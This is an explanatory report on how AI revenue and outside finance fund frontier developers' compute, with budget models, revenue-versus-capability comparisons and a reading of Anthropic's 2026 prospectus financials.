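# How AI adoption and revenue affect the pace of frontier capability growth

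## How revenue and expectations reach the compute budget

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. One of their largest costs is compute, which means the chips, data centres and power used to train, test and run AI models. The term can also mean the amount of calculation those machines perform. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute for a current frontier training run costs about $500 million and projects that the next generation of models will need between $1 billion and $10 billion each. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

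If customers adopt AI more slowly than AI companies hope, money for compute could run short, and AI capabilities could then improve more slowly. But the money could also keep coming, because the people who supply it may care more about revenue in 2030 than about revenue this year.

### The loop from capability to compute

Better AI models attract users, and the revenue from those users, together with outside funding, pays for the compute used to build still better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, describes this economic feedback loop as a chain in which AI capabilities raise economic output, output finances compute, and compute raises capabilities. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or one AI firm's revenue. If it means one firm's revenue, the loop can operate without an economy-wide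 boom, and Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this is already happening.

AI developers divide their compute between serving compute, which runs finished models for customers and brings in revenue, and research compute, which is used for experiments and training new models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 why a developer needs both. A company that used all its compute for training would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. A company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. Amodei used an even split as a simplified example, but serving accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

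Developers also find better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Multiplying physical compute by this efficiency gives effective compute. Finding better algorithms takes experiments that need compute, so a shortage of money can slow algorithmic progress too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. In their model, time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's own compute projection, they find that AI reaches month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. They call their experimental evidence limited, and their model's assumptions exclude a runaway acceleration from software alone.

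### Adoption is not revenue

"Adoption" can mean breadth, which is how many people or firms use AI, or depth, which is how much each of them uses it. Revenue depends on both, and on price:

revenue = number of users × use per user × price per unit of use

AI adoption is already broad. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, though that number includes people who ask a free chatbot one question a week and pay no subscription. Depth of use inside companies looks much more limited. In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), a contributor who works with firms on AI writes that many of them still run basic applications that older models could handle, plus a handful of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks of several steps). This is one person's experience, not a survey. Depth can also shrink. Hindustan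 Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that companies have begun to cap their engineers' AI use.

Adoption can rise without increasing revenue when prices fall. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, Tom's Hardware reports. A customer who saves 40% per task has to run two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. A few heavy users can also raise revenue even if adoption barely spreads. Meta and Microsoft alone have spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models.

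A run rate scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year, so it can be much higher than the revenue a company has booked so far that year. Anthropic booked $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Multiplying that quarter's revenue by four gives a run rate of about $46 billion.

### The budget identity

A developer's compute budget for a year has two sources:

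B = sR + F

A developer's compute budget is B = sR + F, where R is its revenue from AI, s is the share of that revenue it spends on compute, and F is external finance, meaning money from investors, lenders, suppliers or a parent company's other businesses. For Google, F includes what its parent, Alphabet, earns from search advertising. The equation is true by definition, because every dollar in the budget comes either from AI customers or from somewhere else. The balance between the two can shift quickly. As a share of sales, Anthropic's compute spending fell from 251% in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026.

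Disappointing revenue acts on this budget twice. The direct effect is that R is smaller, so sR is smaller. The indirect effect runs through the people who provide F. They are buying a claim on future revenue, and they treat current revenue as evidence about it. When the figures disappoint, they revise their expectations and then lend less, ask for a higher return or stay away. If s stays constant, one dollar of revenue more or less changes the budget by

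dB/dR = s + dF/dR

The size of s can be read from a company's accounts. The dispute is mostly about dF/dR, the response of outside money to revenue.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue, spends all of it on compute (s = 1), and gets another $20 billion from outside. Its compute budget is $30 billion. It hopes to triple its revenue next year.

| Next year | R | F | B | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
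| Revenue triples, F holds | 30 | 20 | 50 | +67% |
| Revenue only doubles, F holds | 20 | 20 | 40 | +33% |
| Revenue only doubles, F halves | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0% |

Suppose a developer's revenue doubles from 10 to 20 when it had expected 30. If investors still contribute the planned 20, the compute budget is 10 below plan but still grows by a third, from 30 to 40. If the shortfall leads investors to halve their contribution, the budget is 20 below plan, twice the missing revenue, and stays at 30 even though revenue doubled.

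Even in the good case, the budget grows too slowly to match recent growth in compute. The budget's growth rate is the average of the growth rates of R and F, weighted by their shares, and F starts at two-thirds of the total. Amodei estimates that the industry's compute grows roughly threefold a year. To match that at constant prices, the developer would need a budget of 90, so F would have to triple as well, to 60. Outside money matters less once revenue makes up most of the budget. With R at 100 and F at 20, halving F only cuts the budget from 120 to 110.

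The example leaves out the lead time, the delay between ordering compute and being able to use it. Amodei puts it at a year or two, so a developer has to base its orders on revenue it has not yet earned. Many orders are purchase commitments, contracts to pay for future compute, often even if the buyer does not use it. According to Reuters, as cited by Observer, Anthropic's commitments total $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% owed regardless of use. Tom's Hardware puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

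For a year that such contracts already cover, B is fixed and F has to cover whatever revenue doesn't. If the developer in the table had signed for 50 and then earned 20, it would need 30 from outside instead of 20, just when investors had most reason to doubt it. In an extreme example that Fortune (2026) also reported, Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He therefore orders less compute than Anthropic's growth trend would justify, so the fear of a shortfall lowers the budget before any shortfall occurs.

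A company with large savings can keep spending outside money for some time after investors stop providing it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion.

### Three answers

One view is that lagging revenue will slow the growth of compute, because investors will lose patience if spending on compute outruns what customers pay. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real possibility and say that companies may cut their investments sharply if those investments fail to earn revenue.

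Others argue that expectations and rivalry will keep scaling funded even in years when revenue disappoints, because boards and investors are focused on eventual returns and fear falling behind competitors that keep buying compute.

The remaining answer is that revenue will grow fast enough for the question not to arise. Amodei finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

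In terms of the identity, throttling requires that R falls short and that F fails to make up the difference. The rivalry argument is that F holds or rises when R falls short, while optimism about revenue concerns R alone. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) states that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. Believers in throttling and believers in fast revenue can both accept that condition and disagree about whether the industry will meet it. Someone who relies on rivalry has to argue that compute can keep growing exponentially for years without meeting it.

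How long expectations can go unmet probably depends on who is spending. In November 2026, Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, judged that Big Tech was unlikely to give up, although Alphabet's shares had just dropped 13% after it reported negative free cash flow (it had spent more than its business brought in). Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had all signalled that they would keep investing in data centres and chips. These companies are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies with profitable older businesses. Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them, have no such profits to draw on.

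The risk of bankruptcy also limits how far rivalry can push compute spending. In the podcast interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a trillion dollars of compute is worth buying if a competitor is buying it. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain, but replied that a buyer whose forecast is off by a single year would go bankrupt first.

### What would count as throttling

Lagging revenue is only one of many reasons capability growth could slow. A slowdown would count as throttling if revenue across the industry came in below what buyers and lenders had planned for, and they responded by ordering less compute than suppliers could have delivered. After the lead time, compute and capabilities would then grow more slowly than they otherwise would have. Revenue, compute and capabilities can all keep growing during throttling. The middle row of the table is an example, even though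 the budget rises by a third.

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a revenue miss at the end of 2026 would mostly affect compute due from late 2027 onwards. It would not explain a slowdown in early 2027 unless developers had dropped contracts with short notice periods. Anthropic has at least one such contract, a deal for SpaceX's chips at about $3.1 billion a month, which it can leave from early 2027 on 90 days' notice.

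The price of compute also helps show whether money or supply is the constraint. Rents should fall if a lack of money leaves chips idle, and rise if buyers are waiting for scarce chips or power. Anthropic states in its prospectus that customer demand exceeds the compute it can get. A company selling shares has an incentive to describe its growth that way, but Anthropic is also paying more for capacity, which fits a shortage of supply better than a shortage of money.

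In a shortage like that, weak revenue may result from too little compute rather than cause it. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to meet its commitments. Thezvi points instead to stronger rival models and perhaps the season. If customers moved to OpenAI, the industry as a whole lost no revenue, so one developer's slow quarter is weak evidence about throttling.

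A fall in F is not proof either. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that long-term US Treasury yields reached levels last seen in 2002 and that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. It says more expensive borrowing and a shortage of power held back construction, not weak demand. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* points out that war, a pandemic or political instability could also turn markets down. In September 2026, industry leaders' calls for slower development made investors nervous about AI spending, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026).

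In practice, these causes tend to occur together. In late November 2026 the yield on bonds of CoreWeave, a large neocloud, rose to almost 18%, which makes new borrowing almost prohibitively expensive. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* links the wider sell-off to uncertain returns, heavy debt, and the prospect of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Only the doubts about returns are part of the throttling story, and we can't tell from a bond price how much they contributed.

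Spending could also slow because it has become so large. The bank J.P. Morgan expects AI capital expenditure, spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, to almost double to nearly $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then grow materially more slowly from 2028, according to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test*. Amodei expects a similar slowdown eventually, because compute cannot keep tripling every year when the economy, even on his hopeful estimate, grows by 10 to 20%. Such a slowdown would be financial, but it would not be caused by slow adoption and could happen even if revenue were exactly on target.

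## Capability, adoption and revenue since 2023

If customers pay for capability, AI companies should earn more as their models improve, and they have. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues have each grown by well over 100% a year, which You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, call extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue. The share of firms that use AI has risen far more slowly, so it matters where the revenue comes from and whether better models explain its growth.

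### The series side by side

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The frontier score is the highest reached by any model to date. Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index, finds that the frontier score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year.

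| | Frontier ECI | ChatGPT weekly users | US firms using AI | OpenAI run rate ($bn) | Anthropic run rate ($bn) | Anthropic booked revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 126 (GPT-4) | 100 million | – | 2 | 0.09 | 0.04 (2023) |
| End of 2024 | 143 (o1) | 300 million | – | 6 | 1 | 0.39 (2024) |
| Late 2025 | 150 (GPT-5) | 800 million | 18% | over 20 | 9 | 4.59 (2025) |
| July–August 2026 | about 163 | over 1 billion | 22% | about 40 (doubtful) | 65 | 16.3 (first half) |
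| September–October 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | about 1.2 billion | – | almost 50 | 74–80 (estimates) | 33.2 (nine months) |

The score of 163 for July and August 2026 is a point on Epoch's trend line, while the other scores belong to the models named. OpenAI announced the user numbers up to 2025. The latest one is calculated from figures OpenAI gave investors in November. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports those figures as about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, or 8.5% of weekly users. The shares of firms come from the US Census Bureau. The table leaves out the Bureau's readings from before November 2025 because it changed its question about AI that month.

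OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, published the company's run rates for 2023 to 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's earliest run rate, $87 million in January 2024, comes from Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). Daily Sabah gives the annual booked revenue from Anthropic's prospectus, and the research firm Sacra adds quarterly figures for 2026 in its company profile, *Anthropic*.

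Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was only half of that. The two measures agree when they cover the same months. Four times Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 is close to the $47 billion run rate it had reported, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* points out.

OpenAI's figure for August 2026 is much less certain. Investors heard in September that the company's run rate was approaching $70 billion, then in October that it was almost $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the difference mainly to an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a different explanation, that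 investors had applied the 70% growth OpenAI reported to their own estimate of $40 billion for August.

The two companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI counts only its 20% share of what Microsoft sells through Azure, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* explains. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue last year. Leaving out the partners' cut would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8%, which is far too little to change its overall growth trend.

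### How much revenue goes with an index point

At the end of 2024 the two companies had a combined run rate of about $7 billion. By July and August 2026 it had reached about $105 billion, or 15 times as much, while the frontier score had risen by about 20 points. Revenue multiplies and the index adds, so the natural comparison is the number of points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue:

points per tenfold = rise in ECI ÷ log₁₀(later run rate ÷ earlier run rate) = 20 ÷ log₁₀(15) ≈ 17

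| | End of 2024 ($bn) | July–August 2026 ($bn) | Multiple | ECI points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 40 | 6.7 | 24 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 65 | 65 | 11 |
| Together | 7 | 105 | 15 | 17 |

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, uses a similar figure, a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 points. Because the difference compounds, revenue would rise 15-fold over another 20 points at the first rate and almost 22-fold at the second.

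Each additional point on the index was associated with about 10% more revenue at OpenAI and 23% more at Anthropic, although the capability frontier was the same for both. The combined figure of 17% averages the two, so it would change if either company took a larger share of the market.

The doubtful OpenAI figure has little effect on the combined result. If the company grew by 70% to reach $50 billion in September, it started from about $29 billion, and using that instead of $40 billion only moves the result from 17 points to 18. The choice of dates matters much more. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2024, the index rose 17 points while revenue tripled, or 32 points per tenfold increase in revenue. From the end of 2024 to the autumn of 2026, using GPT-6 Astra's score and the newest run rates, the figure is about 19. A forecaster who treats any of these numbers as constant is relying on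 less than three years of data, in which the relation has already changed by almost half.

### More customers or heavier use

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in about eight months, so the number of these firms grew by roughly a fifth. Over about the same period, the two companies' combined run rate grew 3.6 times, from $29 billion to $105 billion. If American firms had been the only customers, average spending per firm using AI would have had to roughly triple.

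That calculation is rough because consumers and foreign companies pay too, and the Census Bureau's percentage gives a small shop the same weight as a bank. Anthropic's own accounts offer a better test. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its revenue over the past twelve months was about 1,200% higher than in the twelve months before, or 13 times as large. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what the same customers paid a year ago, was about 900%, so they were paying about nine times as much. Of every $12 of growth, about $8 came from existing customers and $4 from new ones. The split is approximate, since companies differ in which customers they include in the retention figure, but heavier use by existing customers clearly accounted for most of the growth.

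Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small group of customers. More than 11,900 customers have each paid the company at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 have paid more than $10 million. Sacra estimates that the 11,900 account for 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid an average of about $230.

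Some of this growth in spending per customer may come from more people using AI. Application companies buy access to Claude and resell it inside their own products, so one of them can spend ten times as much because it has ten times as many users. AI can also spread from one team to twenty within a large firm without changing the Census Bureau's count of firms that use AI.

OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $20 per weekly ChatGPT user at the end of both 2023 and 2024, so its revenue growth in 2024 came from adding users. By September 2026 the figure was about $42. Part of the increase came from business customers and software developers, whose payments count toward the run rate even if they never use ChatGPT.

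Coding is the most likely reason for the heavier use. Agents can work for hours on a single request, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that a software engineer who runs several of them can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. Tokens are the pieces of text that AI companies count to measure and bill use. Usage-based charges bring in 79% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company earns more when agents run longer. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the biggest driver of the company's growth.

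The share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from coding is harder to estimate. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Claude Code had a run rate of more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, when Anthropic's total was about $14 billion. That is about 18%, but it leaves out everyone who writes code with Claude through another company's product. PitchBook, a financial data firm, puts Anthropic's share of the enterprise coding market at 54% and warns of the risk if coding plateaus.

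This concentration also affects the comparison with ECI, because the index averages over many skills while customers have been paying largely for coding, which may have improved faster than the average. In surveys cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding 1.25-fold at first and fourfold seven months later. The project's forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the effect, but say the trend would still hold unless that bias had also grown.

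### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, slightly above the preliminary figure. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, by Shetti and Basil, describes this as a sharp slowdown.

| | Anthropic ($bn) | Growth | OpenAI ($bn) | Growth | Growth of both together |
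|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | | | | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 48% | | | |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 132% | about 5.7 | | |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 6.7 | 18% | 75% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 10 | about 50% | 48% |

The figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), and the fourth-quarter figure is the annual total minus the earlier quarters. The slowdown looks less alarming when these two quarters are included. Anthropic's revenue grew by 48% in the fourth quarter of 2025, so its 47% growth in the third quarter of 2026 was a return to about that rate after two quarters of unusually fast growth. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

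The run rates are less reassuring. Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July, and Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October, a rise of 23% in three months. Business Standard reports, in *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, that a person at Anthropic's investor presentation told Reuters the company expected to reach $110 billion by the end of the year. To reach that from $80 billion, it would need to grow by 38% in two months.

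Price cuts and restrictions on distillation probably explain only a small part of the fall in Anthropic's revenue growth from 144% to 47%. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%. The company also restricted distillation, in which other developers train their models on Claude's answers. Distillation had brought in 5–7% of revenue. Even if the restrictions had eliminated all of that income, revenue would have grown by only about 60% without the two changes.

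Cheaper tokens can also bring in more money over time. *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary of work by the research group Exponential View, estimates that use rises 12–18% for every 10% cut in price. A seller that cut prices by 10% would then bring in 1–6% more revenue. Anthropic's estimate may leave out some of this extra use.

A third explanation is that a few of the largest customers are switching to their own AI tools. Business Standard reports that Meta and Microsoft have made more use of theirs. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue over nine months but only 21% in the third quarter, so their share in the first half was about 29%. If that share was the same in the first and second quarters, these five raised their spending by only about 6% from the second quarter to the third, while everyone else raised theirs by more than 60%. That would fit this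 explanation much better than the general saturation that Understanding AI raised as a possibility.

Anthropic also lost some growth to rivals. Thezvi, who expects a recovery in the fourth quarter, writes that customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that its data-retention terms put some off its Fable model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that OpenAI won business with new models, price cuts and agents. But OpenAI's gain is too small to fully explain Anthropic's slowdown. OpenAI earned about $2 billion more than it would have if it had repeated the 18% growth that Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports for the second quarter. Anthropic earned about $11 billion less than it would have if it had grown by 144% again. The two companies' combined growth also slowed, from 75% to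 48%, although they added slightly more revenue in dollars than in the previous quarter.

Some analysts blame the slowdown in Anthropic's growth on weaker demand from companies, according to Inc. Russia. It cites a survey of almost 400 companies by the firm Mavvrik, in which one in four said they had delayed or cancelled AI projects. But Mavvrik ran the survey in April and May, during Anthropic's fastest quarter of growth, so the results can't explain why growth slowed in the next quarter.

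### Which way the causes run

Any two series that rise steadily for a few years will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The index rises 14 points a year, so it takes about 15 months to gain 17 points, and "tenfold per 17 points" means that revenue grew tenfold about every 15 months. For anything else that grew exponentially over this period, each tenfold increase would also correspond to a fixed number of index points.

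Revenue has not sped up whenever capability did, which would have been stronger evidence of a link between them. The frontier score kept rising along the same straight line through 2025 and 2026, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 144% and then fell to 47%. In the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic grew by 144%, OpenAI grew by 18%. Sacra notes that many companies use both suppliers and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. A supplier's revenue over a few months therefore depends heavily on its lead over the nearest rival. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that if enough developers are close to the frontier, competition can keep revenue down however much capability rises.

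The better argument that capability drives revenue is that customers can only pay for hours of an agent's work if the model can work for hours. Earlier chatbots couldn't, so no sales effort would have persuaded a bank to run thousands of them overnight. This explains why revenue per customer could jump once agents worked, even without many new firms adopting AI. It also suggests that revenue may rise in steps, as models become good enough for one kind of work after another, and that a smooth ratio between revenue and index points would miss those steps.

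Compute could also be driving both. Friar sets OpenAI's compute beside its run rate:

| | Compute (gigawatts) | Run rate ($bn) | Run rate per gigawatt ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | over 20 | about 10.5 |

She concludes that OpenAI's ability to serve customers grows with its compute, and that more compute would have brought faster adoption and more revenue. The machines that serve customers also train the models, so extra compute can raise capability and sales together even if neither affects the other.

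The ratio is very stable, but three annual figures can't show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. Friar also writes that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals". If the company orders compute to match the demand it expects, revenue and compute will rise together even if a shortage of compute never limits sales. Friar is also a finance chief who needs investors to pay for more data centres, so she has an obvious reason to prefer the view that compute drives revenue.

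Anthropic's revenue has been less stable relative to its compute spending. In the first nine months of 2025, it brought in 58 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. In the same months of 2026, it brought in $1.77. Better models, higher utilisation or a larger share of compute for customers must have contributed a great deal to this threefold rise. Plentiful compute was also not enough for OpenAI to keep up. It grew far more slowly than Anthropic in the spring of 2026, even though it had contracted for twice as much future capacity, according to an estimate cited by Second Thoughts.

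Scarce compute probably held back use that spring. Demand grew faster than supply, and AI companies, especially Anthropic, tightened their usage limits and moved customers from flat rates to usage-based pricing. But a shortage supports prices even as it reduces the amount sold, and Anthropic's revenue grew fastest in these months. In the third quarter, the company added $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Its compute bill rose by almost 80%, while revenue rose by 47%. If a lack of chips had been the only limit on sales, revenue should have risen more, unless most of the new capacity went to research or the higher price meant that Anthropic got little extra compute for its money.

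The series can't yet show much about how revenue affects capability, the last link in the loop. Compute takes a year or two to arrive, so the models at the frontier in mid-2026 mostly ran on compute that developers had ordered when OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of between $7 billion and $29 billion. Revenue from 2026 came too late to pay for those models, and most of what it buys will go into the models of 2027 and 2028. Money could also matter even though the index has risen in a straight line. If each further point costs more than the one before, developers needed rapidly growing budgets just to keep the frontier moving at 14 points a year.

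## Who has paid for frontier compute

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned enough in 2025 to pay for its compute, so investors, suppliers and lenders paid for the rest. Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute bill early in 2026. Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of who pays for frontier AI, because no other standalone frontier developer has published a full set. The company published them in October 2026 in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November.

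| Anthropic ($bn) | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.39 | 4.59 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about 2.4 | 7.33 | 8.95 | 9.86 |
| Operating result | −2.98 | −8.06 | −0.69 | −0.57 |
| Net result | −8.31 | −41.97 | −80.75 | −23.29 |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | – | 20.3 | 131.7 | 131.9 |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The annual results come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), which reports that the 2025 operating loss includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The estimate of the 2024 compute bill is based on Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026), which reports that compute cost three times as much in 2025 as in 2024. The compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 is the nine-month total in CNN Chile's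 *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) minus the first-half total.

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute matters more for the future because it made up half of the quarter's compute bill.

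### Customers

Customers want a product that works, and they can withdraw their money faster than other funders. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and the company warns that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that two customers provided about a fifth of revenue in the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026) says in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that slower demand could hurt Anthropic's margins because its cloud bills would stay high.

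Serving those customers cost Anthropic at most $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill. This is an upper limit because it counts everything Anthropic lists as "cost of revenue" as compute. A year earlier, the upper limit was 44%. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

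Based on these figures, Anthropic kept only 2% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. That was about $23 million, while research compute cost at least $1.2 billion, so outside money paid for almost all of it. A year later, the company kept 66%, or about $10.7 billion. This money from customers could have paid for all the research compute, with almost $5 billion left for wages and other costs.

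Part of this improvement may come from the shortage of chips. Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides them between research and customers. With more compute, it could serve more people, perhaps at lower prices, and serving costs would take a larger share of revenue. So the 85% of revenue left after serving costs alone is not a reliable guide to what the company would keep if compute were plentiful.

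### Shareholders and noteholders

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a single $65 billion round in late May 2026 that supplied almost half of the $141.1 billion Anthropic has raised. The company's cash and short-term investments rose by $111 billion in the first half of the year. Operations contributed only $3.9 billion of that, some of which came from the timing of customers' payments and suppliers' bills. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, put the interest on Anthropic's cash at more than $1 billion for the half-year, which is more than the operating loss.

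Shareholders expect their shares to rise in value. They cannot ask for their money back, but they can refuse to buy more shares. Once a company is listed, they can also sell their shares, which takes no cash out of the company but lowers the price at which it can issue new ones. The company therefore keeps the money it has already raised between funding rounds, but is very vulnerable to a loss of investor support when it needs to raise more. The share sale that Anthropic planned in November 2026 would raise $56–63 billion before fees, at the prices in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

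Shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic spend less on compute. A special share will give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, so other investors will not be able to outvote them. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares if the company does well. If the company fails, the lender has a claim before shareholders do. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic still owed Amazon $6.2 billion in notes. It can draw up to $77 billion more in notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

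Anthropic's net loss is much larger than its operating loss because of these notes. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for a note that converts into 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $100 billion to $300 billion, the note is worth $3 billion. The company now owes the investor something worth $2 billion more than before, so under accounting rules it must record a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid no money. If the company's value fell instead, it would record a gain.

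Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion. Changes in the value of notes and similar contracts accounted for $94.3 billion of this, and another $10.4 billion came mostly from recording the assets and liabilities created by its financing deals with partners. The revaluation takes no money away from compute. Its cost falls on the other shareholders, because the noteholders end up with shares worth far more than they lent. The operating result and the cash balance are much better guides than the net loss to what Anthropic can afford.

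### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published accounts, but the writer Ed Zitron obtained its audited figures for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. The company lost $20.92 billion on its operations, and its net loss was $60.4 billion. About $40 billion of the net loss therefore came from outside its operations, which Cape Fear Advisors attribute to the same kind of revaluation.

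That year, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue and Anthropic spent $2.76, or $2.43 without its legal settlement. Close to half of OpenAI's costs, about $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

A deal is circular when a supplier gives money to a customer who then spends it on the supplier's products. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic works like this:

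1. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and has promised up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met.
2. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036. An announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, puts the new capacity from Amazon at up to five gigawatts.
3. Amazon counts Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue. It also keeps a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude.
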